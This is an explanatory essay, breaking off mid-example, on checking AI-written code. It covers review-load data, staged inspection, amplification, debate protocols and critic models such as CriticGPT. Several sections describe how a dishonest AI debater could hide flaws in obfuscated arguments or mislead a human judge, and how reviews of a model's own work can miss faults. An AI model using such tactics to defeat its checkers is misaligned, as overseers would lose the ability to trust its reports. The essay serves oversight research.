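# Checking software written by AI: staged human review and training a system to debug itself

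## Why code written by AI is hard to check

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program before it goes into use. The reviewer is usually another programmer, who must be able to follow the code. AI systems now write a large share of new code, often as "coding agents" that carry out a whole task from a written instruction. Their code is harder to review because they produce more than people have time to read, and some of it is harder to follow than a colleague's. One proposed solution is to have people check AI-written programs in stages, train the AI system on their verdicts, and then let the system check its own work.

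*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) imagines an extreme case in which a model more capable than its supervisors writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. The supervisors could not reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly. The problem also affects training, because developers steer today's models largely by having people score outputs and then training the models to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the raters cannot tell good code from bad, nobody knows what behaviour their ratings will produce.

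That case is a thought experiment about superhuman models, but milder versions of it occur in ordinary software companies, and there are now figures on them.

### A small program and its faults

Take an online shop that wants free shipping on orders of 50 euros or more and a fee of 5 euros on all others. That rule is a specification: a statement of what a program is supposed to do, against which someone can judge it correct or faulty. An AI system might answer it with this:

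```
def shipping_fee(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The function contains a fault, or bug, which is a place where a program departs from its specification. An order of exactly 50 euros should ship free, but the function charges 5 euros because its second line has `>` instead of `>=`. The function is correct for every other amount.

To discover this, the shop needs a test oracle, which is any means of deciding whether a program's output for a given input is right. An employee who knows the rule can serve as the oracle, and so can a table that lists the right answer for each input. If the table has only two rows, a fee of 5 for an order of 20 and a fee of 0 for an order of 80, the function passes. If the table also has a row for 50, the function fails. The first two rows are correct, but they don't cover the amount that the function gets wrong.

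The repair would reach the shop's code as a pull request, a proposed change that goes to review before it joins the main program. A checker is whatever accepts or rejects the change. It can be a colleague who reads the change, a suite of tests, a second AI model, or a proof checker, which is a program that accepts code only if it comes with a valid mathematical proof that the code meets its specification.

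All of this assumes the specification is correct. If the shop's owner meant "over 50 euros", the code was right and the specification was wrong. Comparing the two would not reveal this, which is part of why Burns and colleagues worried about the user's *intentions* as well as the written instructions.

### Amount, difficulty and interaction

A program can get beyond its reader in several ways, and they call for different remedies.

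The most obvious difficulty is the amount of code. Someone who could read 400 lines an hour without tiring would need 2,500 hours to read a million lines, which is more than a year of full working weeks, even if every line were as simple as the four above. More readers would help with this, at least in principle, because ten people can each read a different part.

Difficulty has little to do with length. This single line computes the average of two whole numbers, rounded down:

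```
(a & b) + ((a ^ b) >> 1)
```

The line above is correct, but a reader who skims it won't see why. In binary, `a & b` has a 1 wherever both numbers do, `a ^ b` has a 1 wherever only one of them does, and `>> 1` halves a number. A 1 that appears in both numbers counts twice in their sum and a 1 that appears in only one counts once, so a + b = 2(a & b) + (a ^ b), and the line computes half of that. A programmer might write it this way because a + b can exceed the largest number the machine can store. A reader who knows the identity can check the line in a minute, but adding ten more readers helps only if one of them knows it.

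Functions that are each correct can still produce errors when they are combined. Suppose the shop corrects its fee function and adds a second function that subtracts vouchers, and each does exactly what its specification requires. The shop's policy is that free shipping depends on what the customer pays after vouchers, but the checkout page works out the shipping before it subtracts the voucher. A customer with a basket of 55 euros and a 10 euro voucher pays 45 and gets free shipping, when the fee should be 5. Reviewers who check either function alone will find nothing wrong, because the fault is in the order in which the checkout page calls them. Ten functions make 45 pairs and a thousand make 499,500. The functions in most pairs never affect each other, so there is less to check than these counts suggest, but somebody has to know which ones do, and that information is not in the lines under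 review. Splitting a program among many reviewers reduces how much each has to read, but it can make this problem worse because no one is then checking how the parts interact.

Kerner (2026) reports in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents* that 67% of respondents to a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, said that pull requests had grown. 58% said they understood the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail. Only 18% said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the architecture of the whole system and how far the damage could spread if it went wrong. LeadDev questioned 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished the survey. It collected their opinions about reviewing and did not measure reviewing directly. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code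 review and so benefits from findings that human reviewers are struggling.

### More code for the same readers

The broadest measurements come from a working paper by two Harvard economists, Fiona Chen and James Stratton. They used records from Jellyfish, a platform companies use to track their engineering work. Reported figures differ because the paper has appeared in more than one version. Woodruff (2026) examined the version dated 14 November in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. That version covers 445 million work events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms between January 2021 and August 2026. Chen and Stratton use differences in when firms adopted AI tools to compare firms before and after adoption.

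After a firm adopted coding agents, its lines of code rose by 44% and its pull requests by 35.7%. Pull requests took 56.1% longer to get approved, and comments per change rose by 38.6%. Chen and Stratton measured finished work by the number of issues resolved in Jira, a program teams use to log their tasks. That number rose by only 13.7%, a result they call borderline.

The October version, with data only to March 2026, reported smaller effects throughout and no statistically significant rise in finished work. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) and TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* are based on that version. They report 30% more lines of code, 23% more pull requests, and an increase in average review time from 7.03 to 10.48 days. The headline that agents produce more code but no more software is therefore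 a little out of date. The increase in code is still much larger than the increase in finished software, though, and the same gap appears in other data. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang matched more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub with records of their AI use. They estimated that successive generations of AI tools together raised coding activity by 180% but the number of releases by only 30%.

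Reviewers at the firms Chen and Stratton studied seem to be reading the extra code more carefully. The time that staff spent on coding fell by an estimated 22.7% while the time they spent on review rose by 43.4%, and bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff had argued days earlier that most teams approve code with little scrutiny, but he withdrew the claim when he saw these numbers. He now thinks the review queue is working as a safeguard, because reviewers send back the worse code that comes in and customers see no more bugs than before. His reading is fair, but the evidence has limits, most of which he points out himself. The paper has not been peer reviewed, it has no data on outages, and bug reports cover only the bugs that someone noticed. Firms that pay for engineering analytics are also probably more careful than most.

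In the same data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. This matters for the problem of interaction because a firm can hire more reviewers quickly, but they won't already know its system.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized business software firm whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year with the help of AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The study compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change in output over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

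The company hit its target in the tenth month, when pull requests per active developer reached 44.3 a month, up from 21.2. It is less certain how much of that increase AI caused, because the tools were not assigned at random. The main estimate by He and colleagues is that AI raised the number by a factor of 1.46, while the raw doubling also includes the effects of other changes at the firm. Whatever the cause, the load on each reviewer about doubled, because the total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold.

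The firm coped mainly by having people review less of the code. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Because the volume of pull requests also grew, roughly nine times as many went through with no human review. The remaining human review became thinner too, as the share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote any comment dropped from about 39% to about 21%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the surge, and reviewers handled the extra load by approving pull requests without comment.

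Even so, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, known as reverts, declined slightly. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. Both numbers are weak evidence of quality. The merge rate measures what the checkers accepted, and the checkers had changed, as He and colleagues point out. Reverts are better evidence because they come after the merge, but someone has to notice a fault before undoing it, and the growing volume of pull requests lowers their share. He and colleagues claim only to have evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and they acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and how hard the code will be to maintain.

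Meta has the same problem on a larger scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that over one year the lines of code in each human-submitted change rose by 105.9% and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, with AI agents responsible for more than 80% of the latter increase. Together, these increases mean that each developer sends reviewers about three times as much code as a year before. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling, and some large groups had thousands waiting. Meta built a system called RADAR, which estimates how risky each change is, has an AI model review the safer ones, and accepts those that pass without waiting for a person. It has accepted more than 331,000 changes. Adams and colleagues, who are Meta staff assessing their own company's tool, report that these changes cause production incidents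 at one-fiftieth the rate of the rest. Most of that difference could come from selection, since RADAR is designed to pick the changes least likely to cause an incident.

The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers in general are reading code more carefully or approving it with little scrutiny. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in public code from 224 organisations that work on AI, human comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of pull requests. Pull requests with traces of AI authorship were also less likely to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so a few prolific accounts may be producing it. Across Chen and Stratton's 655 firms, by contrast, comments per change rose far more than the size of a change did. That is an average, however, and some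 of those firms could easily behave like the one He and colleagues studied. That firm also had a public target for merged pull requests, which may have discouraged careful reading because it slows merging.

### The two-step proposal

The pressure on reviewers to stop reading the code is likely to grow. Chen and Stratton simulated the next five years, and according to Woodruff, their model projects that software output will rise by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its present pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding does. Hiring will not close a gap that large, which is why people look for ways to make the AI system do the checking.

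The proposal, which draws partly on a 2018 scheme called iterated amplification, has two steps. First, people validate a program in stages, judging each part before the next one relies on it, so that nobody has to understand the whole program at once. Then developers train the AI system on those verdicts until it finds faults the way the reviewers did, and from then on it checks its own programs, including ones that no person reads. In the shop's case, a reviewer would mark the line containing `>` and explain that it mishandles an order of exactly 50 euros. After training on many thousands of such verdicts, the system should catch boundary mistakes in code nobody has looked at.

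The scheme is attractive because an hour of a reviewer's time, which now goes into checking one pull request, would slightly improve every later check.

It only works if the verdicts are right, or if training can somehow get past the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues ran an experiment on that second possibility. They could not study people supervising a superhuman model, since none existed, so they put a weak model in the supervisor's place. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. Then they measured how much of the distance between the two models the training had recovered:

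performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

The student is the strong model trained on the weak labels, and the ceiling is the score the same model gets when trained on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the value is 0.5. If the student only copied its supervisor's answers, including the errors, the value would be 0.

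On language tasks, a GPT-4 model trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap between the two, and close to 80% when the researchers added a training term that favoured confident predictions. They suggest that a strong model already has much of the relevant knowledge, so training on the labels only needs to draw it out. They argue that a model that can write complicated code should, intuitively, also know whether that code does what the user asked. The result is somewhat encouraging for the second step, but recovery was much poorer when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, the closest of their tasks to judging open-ended work. None of the tasks involved finding faults in programs.

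In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote, and only 14% said their organisations have clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. But 82% also said developers still manually review most or all of that code.

Both steps assume that checking a program is easier than writing one. Burns and colleagues list this assumption, "evaluation is easier than generation", among the features that methods for helping people supervise AI typically exploit. It is true for some checks. Someone who has never written code can confirm that an order of 50 euros should ship free, and a wrong result for that one input is enough to prove the function faulty. Proving the function correct is harder, because even a table of ten thousand amounts leaves others unchecked, and approving a program means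 vouching for those too. The assumption is therefore strongest when someone has already pointed to a fault, and much weaker when the task is to declare that none remain, which is what a system would be doing when it passes its own work.

Working engineers also dispute that checking code is easier than writing it. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) argues that the hard part of engineering has moved from writing code to deciding whether to trust it. In a 2026 survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar, another vendor of code-checking tools, 38% said that AI-written code takes more effort to review than a colleague's, but that doesn't show whether reviewing is harder than writing. The queues at Meta and at Chen and Stratton's firms don't settle the question either, because code would pile up for review once AI can write it with almost no effort, even if checking is easier than writing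 ever was for people, as it may well be.

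## Reviewing a program in stages

Software companies reviewed programs in stages long before AI wrote code, and the best-known version comes from IBM. Fagan's 1976 paper, *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, described it after hundreds of programmers had used it over about three years.

### Fagan's inspections

An inspection team normally has four members. The designer planned the program, the coder wrote it, and the tester writes or runs its tests. The moderator leads the meeting and ideally comes from an unrelated project. If one person both designed and wrote the code, a programmer from a similar project takes the coder's place, so that nobody fills two roles.

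The members first study the material alone. Then they meet, and a reader paraphrases the work aloud, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once. When the others point out an error, the moderator notes it and the team moves on without discussing repairs, because Fagan held that a team works best with one objective at a time. Afterwards the author repairs the errors and the moderator confirms that each one is gone. If more than 5% of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

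Each stage also has exit criteria, conditions the work must meet before it moves on. A design is ready for inspection when each of its statements corresponds to roughly three to ten instructions of code. Code is ready once it compiles without errors. Neither moves on until its author has fixed every known error. Fagan was this strict because repairs early in the process were 10 to 100 times cheaper than repairs late in it.

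Inspection is slow. For operating-system code, Fagan gave rates of 125 lines an hour for private study and 150 lines an hour in the meeting. A team can hold two meetings a day, but each should last at most two hours because teams find fewer errors after that. At those rates, a thousand lines take four people a combined 59 hours or so, not counting repairs. The million-line program that Burns and colleagues imagined would take about 59,000 hours, or nearly 30 years of one person's work. Inspection of ordinary business software went four to six times faster, but a million lines would still take more than six person-years.

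In return, inspections found most of the errors that anyone ever found. Fagan measured this as

error detection efficiency = errors found by the inspection / total errors before the inspection

At the insurer Aetna, a team inspected the design and code of a business program of 4,439 statements and found 38 errors per thousand statements. Testing later found another 8 per thousand, and no more appeared in the acceptance test or the first six months of use, so the inspections had caught 82% of the errors found. In one case at IBM, design and code inspections caught about two thirds of the errors found during development. The formal routine seems to matter too. When IBM compared two samples of code, later testing found 38% fewer errors per thousand lines in the inspected sample than in one that had only had a walk-through, a looser meeting run by the code's author.

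These percentages are probably higher than the true share of errors that reviewers catch. Nobody knows how many errors a program really has, so the total includes only those that somebody eventually found. Fagan warned that his data came from samples and did not represent every situation. Experiments with programs whose errors the researchers already knew have given lower figures. In one that compared three methods, Fagan's inspections caught the most errors, but no more than half of them.

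### Why plausible code is harder to inspect

Fagan's teams read code that a colleague had written and could explain. Spinellis (2026) argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that AI tools have removed a safeguard that came with writing code by hand. A programmer who changes an unfamiliar program by hand has to understand it first, or the change won't work. But if an AI writes the change and it passes the automatic tests, a reviewer may approve it while understanding very little of it, and nothing in the process will show this.

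The reviewer may not notice either. People tend to think they understand how something works, such as a sewing machine or a photocopier, much better than they do, which psychologists call the "illusion of explanatory depth". Spinellis suspects that the same applies to algorithms and designs. Fagan's meetings partly remedy this, since someone who has to paraphrase every branch aloud soon discovers which ones they can't explain. But the person paraphrasing was usually the coder, so with AI-written code a reviewer would have to do it instead.

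Spinellis also expects the faults to be harder to see. People make many different kinds of mistakes, and a second person who thinks differently can often spot them. A language model generates likely-looking text, so its faulty code tends to resemble correct code. People also trust automated systems too readily. They accept wrong suggestions and overlook omissions, such as a missing test or error handler. Omissions were already a problem in 1976. About half of the errors that the Aetna inspections found were logic errors, and most of those were missing logic.

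His evidence comes from psychology and from studies of automation in other fields. It is a reason to expect reviewers to catch fewer faults in AI-written code, but he did not measure any code reviews, so we can't estimate from the essay how many fewer.

### Contracts between parts

Judging a part on its own requires a specification for that part, which programmers call a contract. It lists what the part may assume about its inputs and what it guarantees in return. For the online shop's checkout, the contracts might look like this:

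```
subtract_voucher(basket, voucher)
  assumes:    both are amounts in euros, neither below 0
  guarantees: returns basket minus voucher, but never less than 0

shipping_fee(total)
  assumes:    total is the price of the goods after vouchers
  guarantees: returns 0 if total is 50 or more, otherwise 5

checkout(basket, voucher)
  assumes:    both are amounts in euros, neither below 0
  guarantees: returns the price of the goods after the voucher,
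              plus the shipping fee due on that price
```

To review a program in stages, someone first splits the task into parts and writes a contract for each. Reviewers then judge each part against its own contract, taking the contract's assumptions as given. Finally, they judge the whole, here the `checkout` function, assuming that the other parts meet their contracts. They don't need to read the code inside `shipping_fee` for this last step. They only check that `checkout` gives each function the kind of input its contract assumes, and that the two functions' guarantees together are enough to fulfill the contract for `checkout`.

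With these contracts, a reviewer can find the earlier voucher fault. The checkout page passed the full basket price of 55 euros to `shipping_fee`, but the "assumes" line in that function's contract requires the price after vouchers. The reviewer can now see the fault as an error in the checkout page, rather than having to find it between two correct functions. Without the "assumes" line, the reviewer would have had nothing to compare the input with.

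A program meets its specification if every part fulfills its guarantee whenever its assumptions hold, every caller meets those assumptions, and the top-level guarantee matches the specification. Reviewers have to avoid circular reasoning, in which two parts each rely on the other having already done its job. A proof checker can judge some contracts. When people judge them instead, the conclusion depends on their verdicts being correct, and a large program requires a great many verdicts.

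### Two hundred stages

Suppose a program has 200 stages, 5% of them contain a serious fault, and reviewers catch 70% of those faults. These numbers are invented but not especially pessimistic. The 70% catch rate is slightly higher than the two thirds in Fagan's IBM case, and Aetna's program had 46 errors of all kinds per thousand statements.

On average the program starts with ten serious faults, and three of them escape. Any given stage has a 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015 chance of containing a fault that its reviewer missed. If the stages are independent, the chance that all 200 are clean after review is 0.985 to the power of 200, or about 5%. The result depends heavily on how many faults reviewers catch:

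| Share of faults caught | Faults that escape, on average | Chance that none escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 5% |
| 82% | 1.8 | 16% |
| 91% | 0.9 | 41% |
| 99.5% | 0.05 | 95% |

Two reviewers who each catch 70% of faults would together catch 91% if their misses were independent, but reviewers often miss the same faults. To be 95% sure of a clean program, the shop would need reviewers who miss only one serious fault in 200, a miss rate far lower than any in Fagan's data.

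Removing seven faults out of ten is still well worth doing, but it is a mistake to treat 200 approvals as one approval of the whole program. A stage that passes review has only about a 1.5% chance of containing a serious fault, but a program made of 200 such stages almost certainly contains at least one.

That calculation covers only the faults inside stages. The 200 stages also form 19,900 pairs, and reviewing one stage at a time checks none of them. If one pair in a hundred interacts, there are 199 interactions, about as many as there are stages. If these go wrong as often as stages do, they add another ten serious faults. Fagan's data suggest a smaller number. In his example of a usual distribution of errors, 18% concerned the connections between pieces of code, which would mean about two faults between stages for every ten inside them. But in one group of error-prone modules, the share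 was 31%.

To look for these faults, Fagan suggested inviting the programmers of neighbouring code when the code under inspection had many interfaces. His checklist also had reviewers check whether each call passes the right parameters and handles what comes back. Both methods work when the connection appears in the code as a call. They help less when two stages change the same stored record, or when one stage relies on another finishing first, because reviewers must already know about the connection to look for it.

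### Letting the AI system help with the splitting

A program can be too large even for the person who has to divide it up. Iterated amplification, the scheme behind the two-step proposal, gives that person copies of the model as assistants. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a person receives a question that is too hard to answer alone and asks a smaller question that would help. A copy of the model answers it. After a fixed number of these exchanges, the person uses the answers to answer the original question. The model is then trained to give that final answer directly.

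At first the model's answers are random, so the person does all the work. Once the model has learned to answer simple questions, the person can use its answers to answer slightly harder ones, which the model then learns to answer too. The person working with several copies of the model always gives slightly better answers than the model alone, so the model can keep learning from them. If everything works, the model ends up approximating what an enormous team of copies of that person would answer. Since no person could take part in every exchange, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.

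The person only has to see small pieces of the task, as needed. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network. A person might split this into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two kinds of attack might interact. Stage-by-stage review leaves out such interactions, and this split includes them only because the person thought to ask about them.

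Christiano and colleagues tested the scheme on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network of 64. The model learned to solve them almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, although it was given none. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. However, a short program that could already split each problem stood in for the human, and Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

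Another problem for anyone who hopes to review the stages is that Christiano and colleagues use the split only for training. The finished model answers the whole question at once and may reach its answer in a completely different way, so a person checking its verdict on a program would have no intermediate verdicts to review.

*Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 30 programmers working with programs written by GPT-4. The researchers had GPT-4 write solutions to programming competition problems and picked 30 problems on which its solution failed at least one test. Eleven of the programmers were experts, including six medallists in national or international olympiads. The other 19 could solve medium-level problems but rarely hard ones. Participants received either GPT-4's original program or a version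 rewritten as several smaller functions, each with a description of its subtask. The rewritten version was supposed to behave the same way as the original, faults included, and the researchers checked this on test inputs.

To find out which splits help, Wen and colleagues recorded how the share of passed tests rose while a person worked on a program, and took the area under that curve:

assistive value = ∫₀ᵀ (share of tests passed at time t) dt

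A split scores highly if people repair the program both quickly and completely. The researchers also asked participants what had helped or hindered them. They then gave GPT-4 five pairs of better and worse splits as examples and had it criticise a proposed split, revise it, and choose the best of several candidates.

Non-experts fully repaired 63.3% of the programs with the model's splits and 30.0% without them. Experts fully repaired 90% with the splits and 56.7% without. Each group repaired ten more programs out of 30 with the splits, and non-experts who had them did slightly better than experts who didn't. Non-experts also needed 12 minutes instead of 40 to reach programs that passed 68% of the tests. Nearly all of the benefit came on hard problems.

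The splits often helped by isolating boundary conditions. In one program, separate functions for two special cases led people to notice that a third was missing. In another, a function named `toggle_single_door` revealed that the program handled each door separately, even though the doors in the problem affected one another. A good split can therefore expose an interaction that the code ignores, at least in a program short enough for one person to read.

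When people compared two ways of splitting a program without attempting the repair, they picked the more helpful one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. After seeing examples, GPT-4 picked it 78.1% of the time. This suggests that a manager who divides a program in the way that looks clearest may not make it any easier to check.

The study measured how well people repair programs, which is easier than deciding whether to approve them. Participants were told to debug, and every program they received was faulty. A reviewer who doesn't know whether there is anything to find may stop looking sooner. Wen and colleagues also did not test programs with the subtle errors that people tend to overlook. The splits improved GPT-4's judgments of its own programs, but on one set of problems its accuracy rose only from 10.2% to 42.9%.

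### Debate

In amplification, the copies of the model cooperate. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two models argue against each other instead, with a person as the judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) shows how this might work for a pull request. One model writes the code, and the other claims that a certain function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The first model defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second then disputes a single step, claiming that a library call behaves differently. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the production system runs another version of the library. The judge then only has to look up which version is installed.

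The judge has settled the dispute without understanding the pull request. This would save a great deal of work on a 200-stage program, provided the critic can find the right stage to challenge.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved that a version of this works under certain conditions. One model writes out its entire reasoning. The other names one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks that step together with the earlier results it depends on. If the step is right, the first model wins. When judges answer consistently, the number of human judgments stays the same however long the reasoning is, and an honest model can win with little more work than solving the problem would take. The models train against each other under these rules. Once they are in use, no human judge takes part, and users accept the first model's answer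 as long as the second raises no objection.

The proof requires a complete written argument that a careful person could verify step by step. For a pull request, that means documentation that already answers any reasonable criticism of any part of the code. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of a computation that people can check may be far too long for the AI system to produce, even if the version the AI system can check is short. The practical alternative is to break the argument down only where the debaters disagree, as in the library example.

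### Bad splits and incomplete contracts

Debate still needs a sensible division into parts, because a split can leave something out. If nobody creates a part for refunds, a customer might use a voucher, return the goods and receive the full price in cash, even though every existing part meets its contract. A split can also mislead. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), ran debates between people and found that a dishonest debater could make a series of true claims that together suggested something false, which left the honest debater with no false claim to attack. They responded by adding a question to every round about which answer the claims support when taken together. This serves the same purpose as the last step of contract-based review, in which reviewers check that the guarantees of the parts together imply the guarantee for the whole program.

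Barnes and Christiano met a similar problem in debate, where a debater could make an ambiguous statement early on and decide later what it had meant. They saved a copy of the debater at each statement, so that the opponent could ask what the statement meant and get an answer from a copy that had not seen the rest of the debate. Contracts can be ambiguous in the same way. If the contract for `shipping_fee` did not define "total", the author of either function could claim to have followed it.

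Neither remedy helps when the contract is clear but misstates what the shop's owner wanted, because the critic would have nothing to object to. Fagan's answer was to have his teams also review the design before anyone wrote the code, and the test plan before anyone ran the tests. That gives people another chance to notice a missing requirement, but it still depends on them noticing it. Debate also depends on people, because its final verdicts come from human judgment. In 2024 Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed judges who are wrong about some kinds of question as an open problem, and the 2025 paper still lists it as one.

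### Flaws that nobody can locate

Barnes and Christiano could counter many of the tricks they observed, but not one they named the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build an argument that has a fatal flaw without either side knowing where the flaw is.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of two unknown primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows how to find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater defending the claim that it is prime can pick some number X and say that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which, and the dishonest debater can keep dividing the range into smaller pieces. A judge who follows the dispute down to a single small range will almost always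 find no factor there. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool anyone, because a judge could learn to distrust it. But they found the same pattern in debates about physics problems, where dishonest arguments looked just like honest ones.

Such arguments are easy to construct. The debater picks a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. They argue that the claim supports their answer, then do the same with more claims. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is 1 in 1,024, so the argument almost certainly contains a false step, but the debater doesn't know which one either.

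Code can put a reviewer in the same position. Suppose one of the 200 stages is faulty and nobody has an input that makes the program fail. (With one, a programmer could run the program and compare each stage's result with its contract until one didn't match.) The critic may be fairly sure that a fault exists, because programs of this size usually have some, but it can honestly tell the judge only that each stage has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest critic could say the same about a perfect program. If the judge inspects 20 stages at random, there is a 10% chance that the faulty one is among them.

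Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust a large argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or if it stays correct unless it contains many flaws. They expect the difficulty of meeting either condition to limit amplification as well as debate. The 2024 protocol avoids this difficulty by requiring everything to be written out, but the argument may then be too long to write.

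In prover-estimator debate, a protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2025, the prover splits its claim into smaller claims. The critic, now an estimator, says how likely each one is to be true and no longer has to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim, and a person judges the final claim. The prover earns points for showing that an estimate was wrong, in proportion to how wrong it was.

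This removes the advantage a prover would get from hiding a flaw so well that even the prover can't find it. If one of 200 claims is false and neither the prover nor the estimator can identify which, the estimator can give each claim a 0.5% chance of being false. The prover can't point to a claim for which this estimate is badly wrong, so it earns almost nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable estimator always exists and needs only moderately more computation than the prover. Their proof doesn't show how to build one, because the procedure it uses requires already having the true answers. The paper reports no experiments, so it is unknown whether training would produce such an estimator.

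The price is that the estimator can also defeat correct arguments by expressing a little doubt about every part. An honest prover is safe from this only if its argument is stable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues define with a number ρ. Suppose each part's answer changes with a probability of at most ε. Then the argument is ρ-stable if

probability that the overall conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

Their example is a drug that two thirds of studies found effective. The majority changes only if a quarter of those favourable studies turn out to be flawed, so ρ = 4 regardless of the number of studies. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in its main theorem. Three of the authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version contains the repaired proof.

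A program in which every stage must be right is much less stable. If one of its q stages is spoiled at random, each stage changes with a probability of only 1/q, but the program is certain to be faulty, so ρ = q. The number of debates needed to provide much to learn from in training grows roughly as ρ to the power of d, where d is the number of rounds. If the debaters repeatedly halve the 200 stages, they need eight rounds with ρ = 2, which gives 2⁸ = 256. This is more than the number of stages, so debate would save nothing over checking them all. Splitting the program into 200 claims at once doesn't help, because the bound on the estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of claims in a round.

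Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a prover can make its case more stable by supplying many tests. No single test has to be convincing if together they make it likely that the code works. This would suit claims about a program's typical behaviour, but it is less helpful for a fault like the one at exactly 50 euros, which a thousand tests of other amounts would not detect. If the prover can't find a stable argument, the protocol leads to rejection, so the shop would reject some correct programs but would not reward the prover for faulty ones, at least on average.

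It is an open question whether most real programs allow stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that future protocols could use machine-checked proofs for claims where everything depends on each detail, and debate for claims where the evidence is looser. A program with 200 stages that all have to be right is much more like a mathematical proof than a collection of drug trials, so a large part of it would probably need machine-checked proofs.

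## Training a model to help human reviewers find faults

A model can help a reviewer by reading the code first and pointing out what looks wrong. This is simpler than debate, which needs two models and a judge. The general idea comes from Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), who called it recursive reward modelling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*.

### Recursive reward modelling

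In ordinary reward modelling, people judge some of a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. Reinforcement learning then trains the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. People don't have to look at every output, but they must be able to judge the ones they see.

The recursive version is for tasks whose results people can't judge unaided. Developers first train a model A₁ on a task simple enough for people to judge on their own. A₁ then helps people judge the outputs of a more capable model A₂, which in turn helps people judge A₃, and so on. Leike and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a novel. Judging it means reading the whole book, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, all of which are easier than writing a novel. For a program, the assistant's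 job could be to find faults. Leike and colleagues regarded their scheme as a form of iterated amplification.

Training a model to help reviewers find faults relies on the same assumption as the two-step proposal, that judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues noted that this fails for some tasks, such as yes-or-no questions, and "Is this program correct?" is one of these. They argued that the assumption holds again if the model must also explain its answer, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to produce. This is a good reason to train a model to write criticism instead of verdicts, though it helps more with complaints than with approvals, which remain hard to check.

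They also warned that if the assistants leave some aspect of the work unexamined, training can push that aspect in any direction, and that mistakes may accumulate, with A₁'s errors leading to larger ones in A₂. They left open whether training could prevent this.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

OpenAI later tried the first round of this on code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that read a programming question and ChatGPT's answer, then wrote a critique that quoted passages from the code and commented on them. The model is long out of date, but the paper gives an unusually full account of how to train a critic.

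The researchers first needed code with known faults. Contractors took code written by ChatGPT, edited a subtle fault into it, and described the fault as if they had caught it in review. One example starts from a function that returns n separate empty lists:

```
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]
```

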